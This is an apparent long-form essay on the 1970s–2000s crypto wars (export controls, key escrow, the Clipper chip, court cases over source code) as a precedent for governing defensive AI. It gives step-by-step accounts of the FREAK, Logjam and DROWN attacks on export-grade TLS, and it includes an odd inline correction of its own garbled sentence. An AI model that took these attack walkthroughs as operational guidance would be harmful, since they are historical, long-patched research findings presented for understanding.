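# The crypto wars as a precedent for restricting or spreading defensive AI

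## What encryption does and how governments can restrict it

The crypto wars are a series of disputes, running since the 1970s, over how far governments may limit strong encryption. "Crypto" here is short for cryptography, the science of protecting information with codes, not cryptocurrency. Strong encryption is encryption that nobody, including a government, can break in practice without the key. For most of history, cryptography was used mainly by soldiers and diplomats, and governments had a near-monopoly on the skill. That ended when banks, software companies and then ordinary people began to send money and messages over computer networks. The United States tried harder than any other country to limit who had strong encryption or to keep a way to decrypt it. *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a National Research Council study requested by Congress, remains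 a good guide to what each side wanted.

The crypto wars have become relevant to AI because some models can now find and repair software flaws, and governments and companies must decide who may use these models.

### Keys, ciphers and signatures

Encrypting a message scrambles it so that only someone with the right key can restore it. The scrambling method is called a cipher, and the key is a secret number that a computer stores as a string of ones and zeros (bits). A cipher scrambles the same message differently under each key, so an eavesdropper who knows the cipher still can't read the message without the key.

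Shared-key encryption, in which the sender and receiver use the same key, is centuries old. It is fast, but the two must first share the key without anyone else seeing it, which is difficult for a bank with a million customers. Public-key encryption, which dates from the mid-1970s, removes most of this difficulty. Each person has a matching pair of keys, publishes one and keeps the other private. Anyone can encrypt a message with the published key, but only the private key can decrypt it. An outsider could in theory calculate the private key from the public one, but in a well-designed system this would take far too long to be practical. Because public-key encryption is slow, programs commonly use it only to deliver a short shared key, then encrypt most of the data with that key.

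Besides keeping messages secret, cryptography can prove who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. A digital signature proves both. The sender's program computes a short digest of the message and encrypts it with the sender's private key. The receiver's program decrypts the digest with the sender's public key, makes its own digest of the message, and compares the two. If they match, the message came from the holder of that private key and has not changed on the way. Proving that a message is genuine does not interfere with wiretaps, and the National Research Council observed that cryptography's policy problems came almost entirely from secrecy.

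### The arithmetic of key length

A good cipher leaves an attacker no better method than trying keys until one works. *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security* (Blaze, Diffie and colleagues, 1996) compares this to a safe whose lock gives a burglar nothing to hear or feel, so he has to dial one combination after another. The number of possible keys depends on the key's length in bits. Each additional bit doubles that number, so ten more bits multiply it by 1,024.

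In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American civil liberties group, broke a test message encrypted with the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the 56-bit cipher that the US government had adopted in 1977. Officials had maintained that breaking a single DES message would take multimillion-dollar networks of computers months. EFF built a machine for less than $250,000 that found the key in 56 hours. EFF put the machine's speed at more than 88 billion keys a second. In the chip company Rambus' *Record Breaking DES Key Search Completed*, the designers gave 90 billion, and slightly over 92 billion when the machine found the key. At 90 billion keys a second, trying every key of a given length would take the times below.

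| Key length | Number of keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 72 thousand trillion | 9 days |
| 80 bits | 1.2 trillion trillion | 426,000 years |
| 90 bits | 1,024 times as many as for 80 bits | 436 million years |
| 128 bits | 340 trillion trillion trillion | 120 billion billion years |

On average, an attacker finds the key after trying half of the possible keys. EFF was a little lucky, since 56 hours at that speed covers only about a quarter of the 56-bit keys. Six months later, EFF (1999) combined its machine with nearly 100,000 personal computers volunteered over the internet. Together they tested 245 billion keys a second and found another DES key in 22 hours and 15 minutes. This large effort made the search less than three times as fast, and adding two bits to the key would have more than cancelled the gain.

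The monetary cost of an attack also rises steeply with key length. Blaze and colleagues estimated that an attacker with custom chips could recover a 40-bit key for a tenth of a cent, a 56-bit key for $38 and a 75-bit key for $19 million. The defender's costs hardly change, because encrypting with a 128-bit key typically takes little more computing than encrypting with a 40-bit one. Waiting for faster computers doesn't help the attacker much either. If computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months, as it roughly did at the time, 20 years of progress lets an attacker break keys only about 14 bits longer for the same money. Blaze and colleagues therefore recommended at least 90 bits for new systems.

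Each bit added to a key takes the defender almost no extra computation but doubles the work of an attacker trying every possible key. A government that relies on trying keys therefore can't keep up, whatever its budget, with users who are free to choose their own key length. It has to limit key length or get at the messages some other way.

All of this assumes that the cipher has no mathematical shortcut, and Blaze and colleagues warned that cryptographers consider the assumption rash. Every public-key system they knew of had shortcuts, which is why such systems use keys at least ten times as long. AI has made the warning more pressing. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the AI company Anthropic reported improved attacks on a cut-down version of the cipher that replaced DES, though none that affected a system in use. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed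 that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet. Post-quantum cryptography does not have these weaknesses. It is a newer set of standards that rests on different mathematics and is meant to resist quantum computers.

### The case for access and the case for secrecy

Officials worried that encryption would deprive them of foreign intelligence and evidence of crime. *Needs for Access to Encrypted Information*, a chapter of the National Academies' 1996 study, presents their case in detail.

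American federal and state judges were then approving about 1,000 wiretap orders a year. The law kept the number low by requiring investigators to exhaust other means first, and each order cost an average of $57,000 to carry out. Police therefore used wiretaps in cases where they had little else to go on. The FBI credited wiretaps with stopping a Chicago gang that planned to shoot down an airliner for the Libyan government, and with providing much of the evidence in a Pentagon fraud inquiry that led to the conviction of 65 people. The alternatives were worse, because informants often have shady records that a defence lawyer can use, and someone has to risk going in to plant a hidden microphone. Police also seized written records in far more cases than they tapped phones, so encrypted files looked like an even bigger threat to investigations than encrypted calls.

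Critics fairly questioned the choice of examples, since most wiretap orders concerned drugs and gambling, and in 1988 none concerned arson, explosives or weapons.

Intercepted messages have clear intelligence value: in 1942, Japanese ones let the US Navy concentrate its ships at Midway when they would otherwise have been some 3,000 miles away. Widespread encryption makes useful messages harder to find, even when the encryption is weak. Suppose one intercepted message in 1,000 is worth reading. If most traffic is in plain text, analysts can skim it and focus their code-breaking on the one that matters. If everybody encrypts, they must break all 1,000 to find it, so the code-breaking work per useful message rises a thousandfold.

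Officials argued that restricting encryption could work even if spies and drug cartels could still get strong products. *The Encryption Debate* (Best 1998), a briefing for Congress, recorded the argument of William Crowell, deputy director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency that intercepts foreign communications. Crowell accepted that anyone could buy encryption abroad or download it, but he expected legitimate customers to want products backed by an established American company and thought few firms would trust something off the internet. People continue to discuss sensitive matters over ordinary telephones because telephones are convenient. The National Academies committee likewise judged that criminals are most likely to use whatever the general public uses. If that is right, a restriction can achieve most of its purpose despite many gaps, provided it governs what comes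 built into ordinary products. This version of the officials' case seems to me largely immune to objections about determined criminals, and it is the one to test against the later history.

*Correction: the last sentence above is garbled. It should read: "Pointing to determined criminals does not refute this version of the officials' case, and it is the version that the later history has to test."*

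The evidence at the time was weaker than officials' warnings suggested. The committee found in 1996 that encrypted phone calls had not yet caused police significant trouble. Two years later, Best cited an estimate that investigators had encountered encryption in 500 to 1,000 criminal cases, and that the number was growing by 50 to 100 percent a year. The estimate counted cases involving encryption, whether or not it had stopped investigators. The FBI's director, Louis Freeh, was predicting future harm when he told Congress that encryption would "ultimately devastate our ability to fight crime and terrorism".

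Users had simpler reasons for wanting encryption. Banks moved millions of dollars in single electronic transfers, companies had plans and formulas to protect for years or decades, and a patient's medical history may need protection for life. Foreign intelligence services were stealing trade secrets as well as military ones. Human rights workers had to hide their messages from the governments they were reporting on. Encryption also prevents crime by stopping thieves from reading and using card numbers, and it improves national security by helping keep intruders out of the power grid. The usual contrast between privacy and security obscures these benefits.

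The National Research Council committee called the interests on both sides legitimate and concluded that wide use of encryption would do more good than harm. It also thought wide use was inevitable in the long run. Officials had often appealed to secret evidence, but the 13 of the 16 members who had clearance to see it thought the public could settle the broad policy without it. The committee wanted export rules relaxed, but it wanted some of them kept to "buy time" while the intelligence agencies adjusted.

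### Four ways to restrict encryption

A government can limit exports through export controls, which require a government licence before goods, software or knowledge go to foreigners. The United States classed cryptography as a munition, and in the mid-1990s it generally limited mass-market software for export to 40-bit keys (the 12-second row of the table). Americans at home could use encryption of any strength. The method's weakness is that it depends on foreigners having no other supplier.

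Governments can restrict encryption through key escrow, in which an outside agent stores a copy of each key so that officials can obtain it with legal authority. The US government promoted this from 1993, starting with the Clipper chip, a telephone encryption device. Some businesses wanted spare keys for their own reasons. The former finance chief of one insurance company locked its operations behind a password that only he knew, then demanded his last paycheck, a letter of reference and $100. But a company that keeps its own spare key chooses who guards it, and opponents of the government's plan objected that escrow is only as reliable as whoever holds the keys.

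A government can require manufacturers to build in exceptional access, which is any means for officials to read encrypted data without the user's cooperation, and leave the method to them. Key escrow is one form of exceptional access. In 1997 the House Intelligence Committee backed a ban on selling any encryption product that did not give authorized officials immediate access, though Congress never passed it. Such a rule would most affect end-to-end encryption, in which only the sender's and receiver's devices hold the keys. The company carrying the messages cannot read them, even under a court order, so the company would have to redesign the product to comply.

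Finally, a government can control research. US export law covered technical information as well as products. In 1998, the Electronic Frontier Foundation published the complete design of its key-search machine as a printed book because posting the same pages online might have been a crime. Research controls apply earlier than the others, before there is a product to license. They can also prevent people who would have fixed a weakness from learning about it.

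### From encryption to defensive AI

These methods reflect a choice between centralizing a defensive technology, which means keeping it with a government or a small approved group, and diffusing it, which means letting anyone obtain and use it. One option in between is vetted access, in which a company releases a capability only to users whom it or a government has approved. An open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, is about as diffused as AI can be, because nobody can recall the copies.

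Defensive AI is AI that protects systems or people, chiefly by finding and repairing software flaws. In its August 2026 open letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, OpenAI said that AI was already giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses that had built up over years. It also expected AI-enabled attacks to become far more widespread within months. The first claim can be used to argue for spreading defensive AI and the second for restricting it, but people on either side can accept both claims.

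RAND, the policy research organization, examined encryption, nuclear technology, the internet and genetic engineering as possible models for governing AI, and noted that people were already using such comparisons to justify their proposals. The encryption cases can show whether each restriction kept the technology from the people officials were worried about, and how much it harmed everyone who needed the protection. Those lessons may not transfer to AI, because a cipher only locks data, while an attacker could also use a flaw that a model finds for a defender to repair.

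## US export controls on encryption and the weaknesses they left

Congress never limited the encryption that Americans could use at home, but officials applied its laws on weapons exports to encryption. Through most of the 1990s, these export controls limited the strength of encryption in ordinary software, both in the United States and abroad. Web software still included some of the weakened encryption in 2015 and 2016, when researchers showed how to attack it.

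### How encryption became a munition

The US developed its peacetime export controls during the Cold War. According to the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996), the Export Control Act of 1949 gave the executive branch broad power to decide which goods and technical data needed an export licence, and largely exempted its rules from public comment and court review. The State Department came to run the Munitions List, which covered items "inherently military in character", while the Commerce Department ran a list of dual-use goods, which have both military and civilian uses.

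Officials put cryptography on the Munitions List in 1954, when this made sense. Diffie and Landau (2005), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, point out that the market for encryption was then almost entirely military. (Diffie co-invented public-key encryption, and both authors are critics of the controls.) The listing stayed in place after banks and computer makers began to need encryption too. Officials tried to distinguish military from civilian products by strength, but a cipher that can protect a billion-dollar bank transfer can protect a top-secret message equally well.

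Exporting a munition was slow and uncertain. The exporter needed advance approval from the State Department, which the NSA advised. Approval took weeks or months, often longer than a company took to buy a whole computer system. The exporter also had to name the final customer, but software makers who sold through dealers often didn't know who that was. The sales contract had to restrict the foreign buyer's use and resale of the product.

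The National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996) compares the State Department's export control list with the Commerce Department's. The State Department had no deadline, could refuse a licence simply because the export was against the national interest, and could ignore that foreigners already sold the same product. No court could review its decision. The Commerce Department had to decide within 120 days, on specific grounds, and take foreign supply into account, and exporters could challenge its decisions before a judge. Companies therefore badly wanted their products on the Commerce list.

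By 1990 the government had moved products that only proved identity or detected tampering from the State Department's export controls to the Commerce Department's. Products built solely for banking transactions could use encryption of any strength. In 1992 the NSA agreed with the software industry that mass-market software could also move, after a quick review, if it used either of two ciphers owned by RSA Data Security with a 40-bit key. If the software used public-key encryption to deliver that key, the public key could be no longer than 512 bits. The software also had to prevent users from changing the ciphers or key lengths. The State Department published these conditions in its newsletter and could change them without public comment.

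Forty-bit keys probably pleased neither side. Diffie and Landau estimate that a personal computer of 1992 could find such a key in about a month, which is too soon for a personnel file to be safe. But even weak encryption, once common, made it harder for the NSA to pick out the messages worth reading.

### How an export rule weakened products at home

Diffie and Landau give commercial reasons why many American companies did not sell strong encryption even at home. The typical US computer company made more than half its sales abroad, so it needed a product it could export. Adding encryption to a finished product works badly, so the company had to decide on encryption early in the design. Making two versions was expensive, and the two had to work together. Foreign customers would also know from the stronger American version that theirs was inferior.

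*Doomed to Repeat History* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) reports that Apple, Microsoft and Lotus paid to make separate foreign versions, but many other companies could not afford to. Even before the 40-bit rule, American companies in the 1980s had little incentive to develop strong encryption that they could not sell abroad, according to *Regulating Contested Reality* (Foley, 2019).

Netscape, whose browser introduced many people to the web, offered a US edition with 128-bit keys and a weaker international edition with 40-bit keys. Downloading the US edition was enough of a nuisance that most users, including most Americans, ended up with the international one. William Crowell of the NSA had predicted something close to this when he argued that people would go on using whatever was convenient.

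### PGP, the printed code and the Netscape break

Unlike companies, the programmer Phil Zimmermann had no sales to lose if he broke the export rules. In 1991 he released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free email encryption program that combined public-key and shared-key encryption and used keys far longer than the rules allowed. PGP was posted only on American sites, but foreigners downloaded it, and the government treated posting software on the internet as exporting it.

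Kehl and colleagues write that the Justice Department investigated Zimmermann for three years. Diffie and Landau write only that a grand jury in San Jose looked into the matter for more than a year. Prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 and gave no reason.

Diffie and Landau suspect that a book contributed to the government's decision not to prosecute Zimmermann. In 1995 MIT Press published all of PGP's source code, the human-readable text of the program, in a typeface designed for scanners. A reader abroad could buy the book, scan the pages and have a working program. The government did not try to stop publication. A trial would probably have forced prosecutors to explain why the First Amendment's protection of free speech covered the code on paper but not on a disk.

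In 1994 an engineer, Phil Karn, asked the State Department whether he could export the textbook *Applied Cryptography* and a disk containing the code printed in it. The department answered that he could export the book freely but that the disk was a munition. Karn sued, and a judge dismissed his claims in 1996.

The distinction between printed and electronic source code could not keep knowledge from foreigners, since one person with a scanner could turn a book back into a file for everyone else. It made more sense as a control on industry, because a software company couldn't build a mass market on customers who had to scan books. When the government moved a software product to the Commerce list, it usually moved only the finished program and kept the source code on the Munitions List, because anyone with the source could easily replace a 40-bit cipher with a stronger one.

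The weakness of the permitted products became public in August 1995, when Damien Doligez, a French researcher, broke an encrypted session from Netscape's export version. Hal Finney, a programmer who had worked on PGP, had posted a recording of the session as a challenge. Doligez found the 40-bit key in eight days with about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers. Netscape replied, correctly, that he had opened only one session and would have to repeat the search for the next. This made the attack a very poor way to steal a credit card number. But Doligez had used ordinary research computers, and computers were getting faster. Three years later, EFF's machine could have done the same search in 12 seconds or less.

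### Two lawsuits over source code

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish Snuffle, a cipher he had written, on paper and online. The State Department told him he needed a licence, and he sued in 1995. In April 1996, Judge Marilyn Hall Patel of the federal district court in San Francisco held that source code is speech under the First Amendment. That December she held that the State Department's licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking. She reached the same conclusion about the Commerce Department's rules in 1997.

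In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld her decision two to one. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas to one another, and that the rules let officials refuse permission for almost any reason, with no firm deadline and no proper court review. The ruling covered source code but not finished programs.

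That opinion is no longer law because the Ninth Circuit withdrew it in September 1999, when it decided to rehear the case before a larger group of judges. The government then relaxed its rules, the rehearing never took place, and the case went back to Judge Patel. She dismissed it in 2003 because Bernstein no longer faced a concrete threat of prosecution.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on the website for his course on computers and the law. In 1998 a district judge rejected his challenge to the export rules, reasoning that source code is mainly a working device and only incidentally a way to express ideas. The Sixth Circuit reversed that ruling in April 2000. It held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, but that the government may regulate what code does under a less demanding test than the one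 for laws aimed at opinions. It added that national security could justify such regulation. The court sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules met that test.

Under the surviving appellate decision, source code is speech, but the government can still restrict it for a good enough reason. That is weaker than striking down encryption controls, which is how people sometimes remember these cases. Neither court had to consider whether the same protection would cover the trained parameters of an AI model. The lawsuits did put pressure on the government, because an appeals court ruling stood against it for four months in 1999. They also reduced the uncertainty that kept people from publishing. John Gilmore, a founder of EFF, had complained in 1994 that the government benefited from unclear rules, because people who had the right to export feared they didn't.

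### From the Munitions List to nearly free export

By then the government was already loosening the controls. In October 1996 Vice President Al Gore announced that commercial encryption would no longer count as a munition, and the following month an executive order moved its export licensing from the State Department to the Commerce Department. A company could now export 56-bit products if it promised to add a way for officials to recover the keys. Diffie and Landau were unimpressed, partly because the State Department's licensing staff moved to Commerce too. The Justice Department also gained a say in export decisions.

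In September 1998 the government dropped the key-recovery condition and allowed companies to export 56-bit products without a licence. Officials were raising the permitted key length about as fast as the permitted lengths became insecure. EFF had broken a 56-bit key two months before this change.

Congress was also losing patience with the controls, and 258 members, a majority of the House, sponsored a bill by Representative Bob Goodlatte to lift most of them. In August 1999 a presidential advisory committee recommended raising the key-length limit for mass-market products to 128 bits. The White House went further on 16 September and promised to remove nearly all limits on retail encryption products of any key length. Kehl and colleagues report that the promise surprised even the campaigners.

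The new rules, issued on 14 January 2000, let companies sell encryption of any strength to individuals and businesses in most of the world, usually after one government review of each product. Programmers could post open source code, which anyone may read and reuse, if they notified the government. The rules still barred exports to countries under US sanctions and restricted sales to foreign governments and armed forces. Encryption designed for military use stayed on the Munitions List. The government gave up most of the restrictions but kept the power to license, and it returned to export controls in June 2026 with an order on two AI models.

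### Foreign supply and the value of delay

Opponents of the controls had argued for years that foreigners could get strong encryption without American help. In June 1999, Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University published a survey that largely supported this argument. They found 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States, at least 167 of which used strong ciphers. Kehl and colleagues add that more than 500 foreign companies made or distributed such products in nearly 70 countries, and that the products were on average comparable in quality to American ones.

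This was partly because the government had published DES so that American companies could use it, and had no effective way to keep the design from foreigners. A defence official told Congress in 1982 that he wanted to keep American technology out of the wrong hands without destroying the industry that produced it. Foley remarks that foreigners developed their own.

Bruce Schneier, Kathleen Seidel and Saranya Vijayakumar repeated the survey in *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (2016). They counted 865 products from 55 countries, of which 546, or nearly two-thirds, came from outside the United States. Because they did this 16 years after the controls had mostly ended, their count is weak evidence of how well the controls worked in the 1990s. It is better evidence of how a new American restriction would have worked in 2016, when hundreds of foreign alternatives already existed.

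Both surveys count products, regardless of how many people used them. That matters because officials did not need to keep every strong encryption product out of foreign markets. After talking to senior officials, the National Research Council committee concluded that one of the two main purposes of the controls was to delay the spread and use of strong encryption. Intelligence officials accepted that they would lose access in the long run. The other purpose was to monitor the industry. A company that wanted a licence had to show the government in detail how its product worked, and the government could steer it towards some designs over others.

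The controls were fairly effective at delaying the spread of strong encryption. Diffie and Landau, who opposed them, call export control "remarkably effective" in reducing the use of encryption both abroad and at home. Web browsers are the clearest example. For about five years, while the web was becoming a mass medium, most of its users had encryption that the NSA could break. Most people didn't seek out strong encryption, though it was available throughout that time.

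It is harder to say how much of the delay the controls caused. Diffie and Landau give other reasons for the slow spread of encryption: it is difficult to build into communication systems, and its costs come up front, while most of its benefits come only once nearly everybody has it. Apple and Google began encrypting smartphones by default only in 2014, long after the export rules had stopped being an obstacle. A fair guess is that the controls delayed strong encryption in mass-market software by several years, and that companies' lack of interest would have delayed some of it anyway.

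It is also unclear what the delay was worth. Most of the intelligence it preserved is secret. The Economic Strategy Institute projected in 1998 that the controls would cost the United States between $35 billion and $95 billion over the next five years, but the government abandoned most of them before anyone could check the estimate. Alan Davidson of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Congress that criminals and terrorists already had the strongest encryption while law-abiding people still lacked it in the products they used. That is true of criminals who took the trouble to get it. Crowell's argument was about the many who wouldn't, and the delay could have helped investigators in their cases. The two claims are compatible, and the disagreement is over how many dangerous people belong in each group.

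### FREAK, Logjam and DROWN

The controls also caused harm much later. To make a secure connection to a web page whose address begins with "https", a browser uses a protocol called Transport Layer Security (TLS), or SSL in older versions. The browser sends the server a list of the combinations of ciphers it can use, the server picks one, and the two then agree on a secret key. Because American software had to be exportable, the designers of SSL and early TLS included deliberately weak "export-grade" combinations. A later version of the standard dropped them, but many programs kept the code so that they could still connect to older programs.

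Specialists wrongly thought that leftover support for weak export encryption was harmless. The cryptographer Matthew Green, in *Attack of the week* (2015), listed their three reasons, all of which turned out to be false: a modern browser and server would choose strong encryption even if the server also offered weak encryption, hardly any servers still offered weak encryption, and breaking a 512-bit key for every connection was too much work.

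Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues (2015), in *A Messy State of the Union*, found the first of the attacks, FREAK. The attacker must be able to intercept and change traffic between the browser and the server.

1. The browser asks for ordinary encryption with RSA, a widely used public-key system. The attacker changes the request to export-grade RSA and passes it on.
2. The server agrees to export-grade RSA. The attacker changes the reply so that the browser thinks it is getting what it asked for.
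3. The server sends a temporary 512-bit public key. The browser never asked for one and ought to stop, but because of a bug it accepts the weak key in place of the server's strong one.
4. The browser encrypts the secret for the session with the weak key. The attacker, who has worked out the matching private key, reads the secret and can then read and alter everything that follows.

The browser and server compare a record of their whole exchange at the end, which should reveal the tampering. But by then the attacker has the secret and can forge either side's part of the check.

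For step 4, the attacker needs the private key, which requires splitting a 512-bit number into its two prime factors. The researchers did this within hours on rented computers. Many servers create one weak key when they start up and reuse it for days, so the researchers did not have to repeat the work for each connection. Virus Bulletin's *FREAK attack takes HTTPS connections back to 1990s security* (2015) reports that breaking the export-grade key of the NSA's website cost about $100. This let the researchers insert content into the public site but not enter the agency's network.

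*Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2019) describes Logjam, an attack that uses the same trick against Diffie–Hellman, another way of agreeing on a key. Both sides use a large prime number *p* and a smaller number *g*. The browser picks a secret number *a*, raises *g* to the power *a*, divides by *p* and sends the remainder. The server does the same with its own secret, *b*. Each side then raises the number it received to the power of its own secret and again takes the remainder after dividing by *p*. Both get the same result, because (*g*^*a*)^*b* equals (*g*^*b*)^*a*. An eavesdropper has to work back from a remainder to *a* or *b*, which is impractical if *p* is long enough, but the export rules limited *p* to 512 bits.

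This attack works even if the browser has no bug. The server signs the numbers it sends, but the signature does not cover the name of the chosen combination. An attacker can therefore request the export version from the server and pass the answer to the browser as an ordinary one with a rather short prime. The attacker must still find the secret exponent *b* before the browser gives up waiting. Most of that calculation depends only on the prime *p*, so it can be done in advance, and 92 percent of the popular sites that offered the export version used one of two primes. Adrian and colleagues spent a week of computing on each prime. After that, breaking a single connection took about 70 seconds, and they could keep some browsers waiting that long by sending harmless warning messages.

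*DROWN* (Aviram, Schinzel and colleagues, 2016) describes an attack that works even when the victim's browser never uses weak encryption. The attacker records about 1,000 modern connections to a server, then alters the encrypted secrets from these recordings. The attacker sends the altered secrets, in some 40,000 attempts, to any server that has the same private key and still accepts SSL version 2, a protocol from the mid-1990s. That server decrypts each message and replies immediately. With an export-grade cipher, only 40 bits of the key used for the reply are secret, so the attacker can try every possibility and learn whether the altered message had the right form. With enough of these results, the attacker can recover the secret of one of the recorded connections. The attack takes about a thousand trillion trial encryptions.

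The researchers scanned the internet to see how many secure web servers each attack could affect.

| Attack | Export-grade remnant | Effort | Servers exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FREAK, 2015 | 512-bit RSA keys | Hours for each server key | More than 25% still offered export-grade RSA |
| Logjam, 2015 | 512-bit Diffie–Hellman primes | A week for each prime, then about 70 seconds for each connection | 8.4% of secure sites among the million most popular; 3.4% of servers with certificates that browsers trust |
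| DROWN, 2016 | 40-bit ciphers in SSL version 2 | Under 8 hours and $440 for each decrypted connection | 33% of all; 22% of those with certificates that browsers trust |

The percentages are not directly comparable. A server in the FREAK row was in danger only when the visitor's browser had the bug, although most mobile and desktop browsers did. The DROWN figure is high because many owners use one private key for several machines. Only 17 percent of secure web servers accepted SSL version 2 themselves, but others were vulnerable because they shared a key with a machine that did, such as a forgotten mail server.

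These numbers make the practical danger look larger than it was. An attacker had to be able to intercept the victim's traffic, which, as Virus Bulletin noted, is easier for an intelligence service than for an ordinary criminal. No one is known to have used DROWN before its discoverers announced it. Software makers issued fixes, and by 2019 the share of servers open to DROWN had fallen to about 1 percent.

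The weaknesses also had causes other than export policy. Beurdouche and colleagues tested eight TLS programs and found serious flaws in six, several of them unrelated to export rules. One flaw let an attacker impersonate any secure website to programs written in Java by skipping steps in the protocol. SSL version 2 had been known to be insecure since the 1990s, and engineers had 15 years to delete the export code. The largest exposure that Adrian and colleagues found involved ordinary 1,024-bit primes, which nobody had weakened on purpose. They estimated that a government able to break one of these primes could eavesdrop on 18 percent of popular secure sites.

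That last attack would have cost millions of dollars, however, while the export-grade attacks cost hundreds. Adrian and colleagues write that the 512-bit limit was meant to leave keys that only the NSA could break. Over the next twenty years, better computers and mathematics made it possible for a university team to break the same keys, and software all over the world, including on American servers, still supported them.

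The decision to permit weak exports caused this damage. If the government had refused to license any encryption for export, the web's designers would have had no reason to write 40-bit and 512-bit options into a common standard. Foreigners would have had to build their own encryption sooner, and American companies would have lost more sales. The 40-bit rule prevented some of those losses by putting a deliberately breakable mode into software that both Americans and foreigners used.

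## The Clipper chip and key escrow

The export rules kept the encryption in ordinary software weak enough for the NSA to break. On 16 April 1993 the Clinton administration offered the public encryption much stronger than DES, on condition that the government kept a copy of every key. The plan would have spread this encryption through a microchip called Clipper, which manufacturers were to build into telephones and other equipment.

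### Why officials thought escrow was reasonable

The immediate cause of the Clipper chip was a device AT&T announced in 1992, which fitted between the handset and base of an ordinary phone and encrypted calls with DES. Matt Blaze, who worked at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011) that officials feared criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps. They persuaded AT&T to replace DES with Clipper and promised to buy a large number of the new phones, and AT&T recalled the old model. Blaze writes that the NSA designed the escrow system in a hurry. But the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 1994), which sets computer standards for the US government, told a Senate subcommittee that the idea had been in development for about five years. Perhaps AT&T's device forced the NSA to turn an old idea into a product quickly.

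Officials told the National Research Council that they had seen three choices. If they did nothing, encryption could spread until wiretaps were useless. If they promoted weak encryption, personal and business secrets would be poorly protected. Strong encryption with escrowed keys seemed to avoid both problems, and a good escrowed product might also reduce demand for encryption that police could not read.

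In *Public Encryption Management* (1993), the White House stressed that Clipper gave the police no new power to listen to anyone, since they would still need legal authority, normally a court order. Officials with a court order could listen to a Clipper user, as they already could to any telephone user, but the user would be much better protected against everyone else. That was a serious argument when most calls had no encryption.

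The scheme was also voluntary. In its *Statement of the Press Secretary* (1994), the White House said that Americans could buy and use any encryption they liked and that it did not intend to change this. Sceptics had some reason to doubt that the policy would last. Ten months earlier, when asked about restricting other encryption products, the White House had said that a policy review would consider it. According to Jarvis and Martin's *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, a study from Royal Holloway, University of London, a classified FBI report of 1992 had recommended banning encryption that the police could not decrypt in real time.

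### How a call and a wiretap worked

Clipper encrypted calls with Skipjack, a cipher the NSA designed. Its 80-bit key was 24 bits longer than a DES key, which meant about 17 million times as many keys to try. The government kept Skipjack secret and released it only in chips built to resist reverse engineering, because anyone who knew the cipher could build a compatible device without the escrow. Five outside experts with security clearances examined Skipjack and reported no significant risk of a hidden weakness, though their time and resources were limited. The NSA published the cipher in 1998, after the government had abandoned Clipper.

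*Key Escrowing Today* (Denning and Smid, 1994) describes the whole procedure from the officials' side. Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, was one of the five reviewers, and Miles Smid managed the escrow programme at NIST. Each chip contained a serial number, a secret "unit key" unique to it, and a "family key" shared by all the chips. An encrypted call went as follows.

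1. The two phones agree on a new 80-bit key for this call, the session key. AT&T's phones used the Diffie–Hellman method for this.
2. Each chip encrypts the session key with its own unit key. It adds its serial number and a checksum, a short number computed from the session key and other data, and encrypts all of this with the family key. The result is a 128-bit block called the Law Enforcement Access Field.
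3. Each phone sends its access field to the other. The receiving chip decrypts the field with the family key and tests the checksum. If the checksum is wrong, the chip refuses to decrypt the call.
4. If the checksum is right, both chips encrypt and decrypt the conversation with Skipjack and the session key.

The two callers had no use for the access field, because their phones already had the session key. It was there for a wiretapper.

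| Part of the access field | Length | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Serial number of the chip | 32 bits | Identifies the unit key that officials must request |
| Session key, encrypted with the unit key | 80 bits | Allows officials to decrypt the call |
| Checksum | 16 bits | Allows the receiving chip to reject a false field |

Two agencies, NIST and a division of the Treasury, shared custody of the unit keys, each holding one of two components. A computer at the chip-programming site generated a random 80-bit number as the first component. It made the second by comparing the first with the unit key, writing 0 where the bits matched and 1 where they differed. For example, with a four-bit key of 1011 and a first component of 0110, the second component is 1101. Comparing the two components in the same way gives back 1011. Either component alone gives no information about the key. Cutting each key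 into two 40-bit halves would have been unsafe, because a dishonest official with one half would have had only about a trillion possibilities left to try.

To listen to a Clipper call, the police had to bring the components together.

1. They obtain legal authority for the wiretap and record the call, including the access fields.
2. A special computer decrypts an access field with the family key and displays the chip's serial number.
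3. The police send the serial number to both agencies and certify that the wiretap is lawful. A government lawyer involved in the case confirms this.
4. Two officers from each agency bring that agency's component on a disk. The computer combines the components into the unit key.
5. The computer uses the unit key to decrypt the session key, and the session key to decrypt the conversation. One phone's unit key is enough, because both directions of the call use the same session key.
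6. The police erase the unit key when the authorized period ends, or earlier.

To protect the keys, officers from both agencies had to watch the programming of every batch of chips, and if one left the room, everyone had to leave. The disks travelled in tamper-evident packages and stayed in safes that took two people to open. By September 1994 the agencies had not released a key for a real investigation.

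The limits on decryption depended more on procedures than on the chip. Anyone who obtained a unit key could decrypt any recorded call that phone had made or would make. When a commenter pointed this out, NIST replied in its *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185* (1994) that administrative rules would control how officials used the key and that future chips could include technical limits. NIST also estimated that the chip could protect its secrets for one to four years against a specialized laboratory with $1 million to $4 million to spend, a sum foreign intelligence services could afford.

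### Blaze's forged access fields

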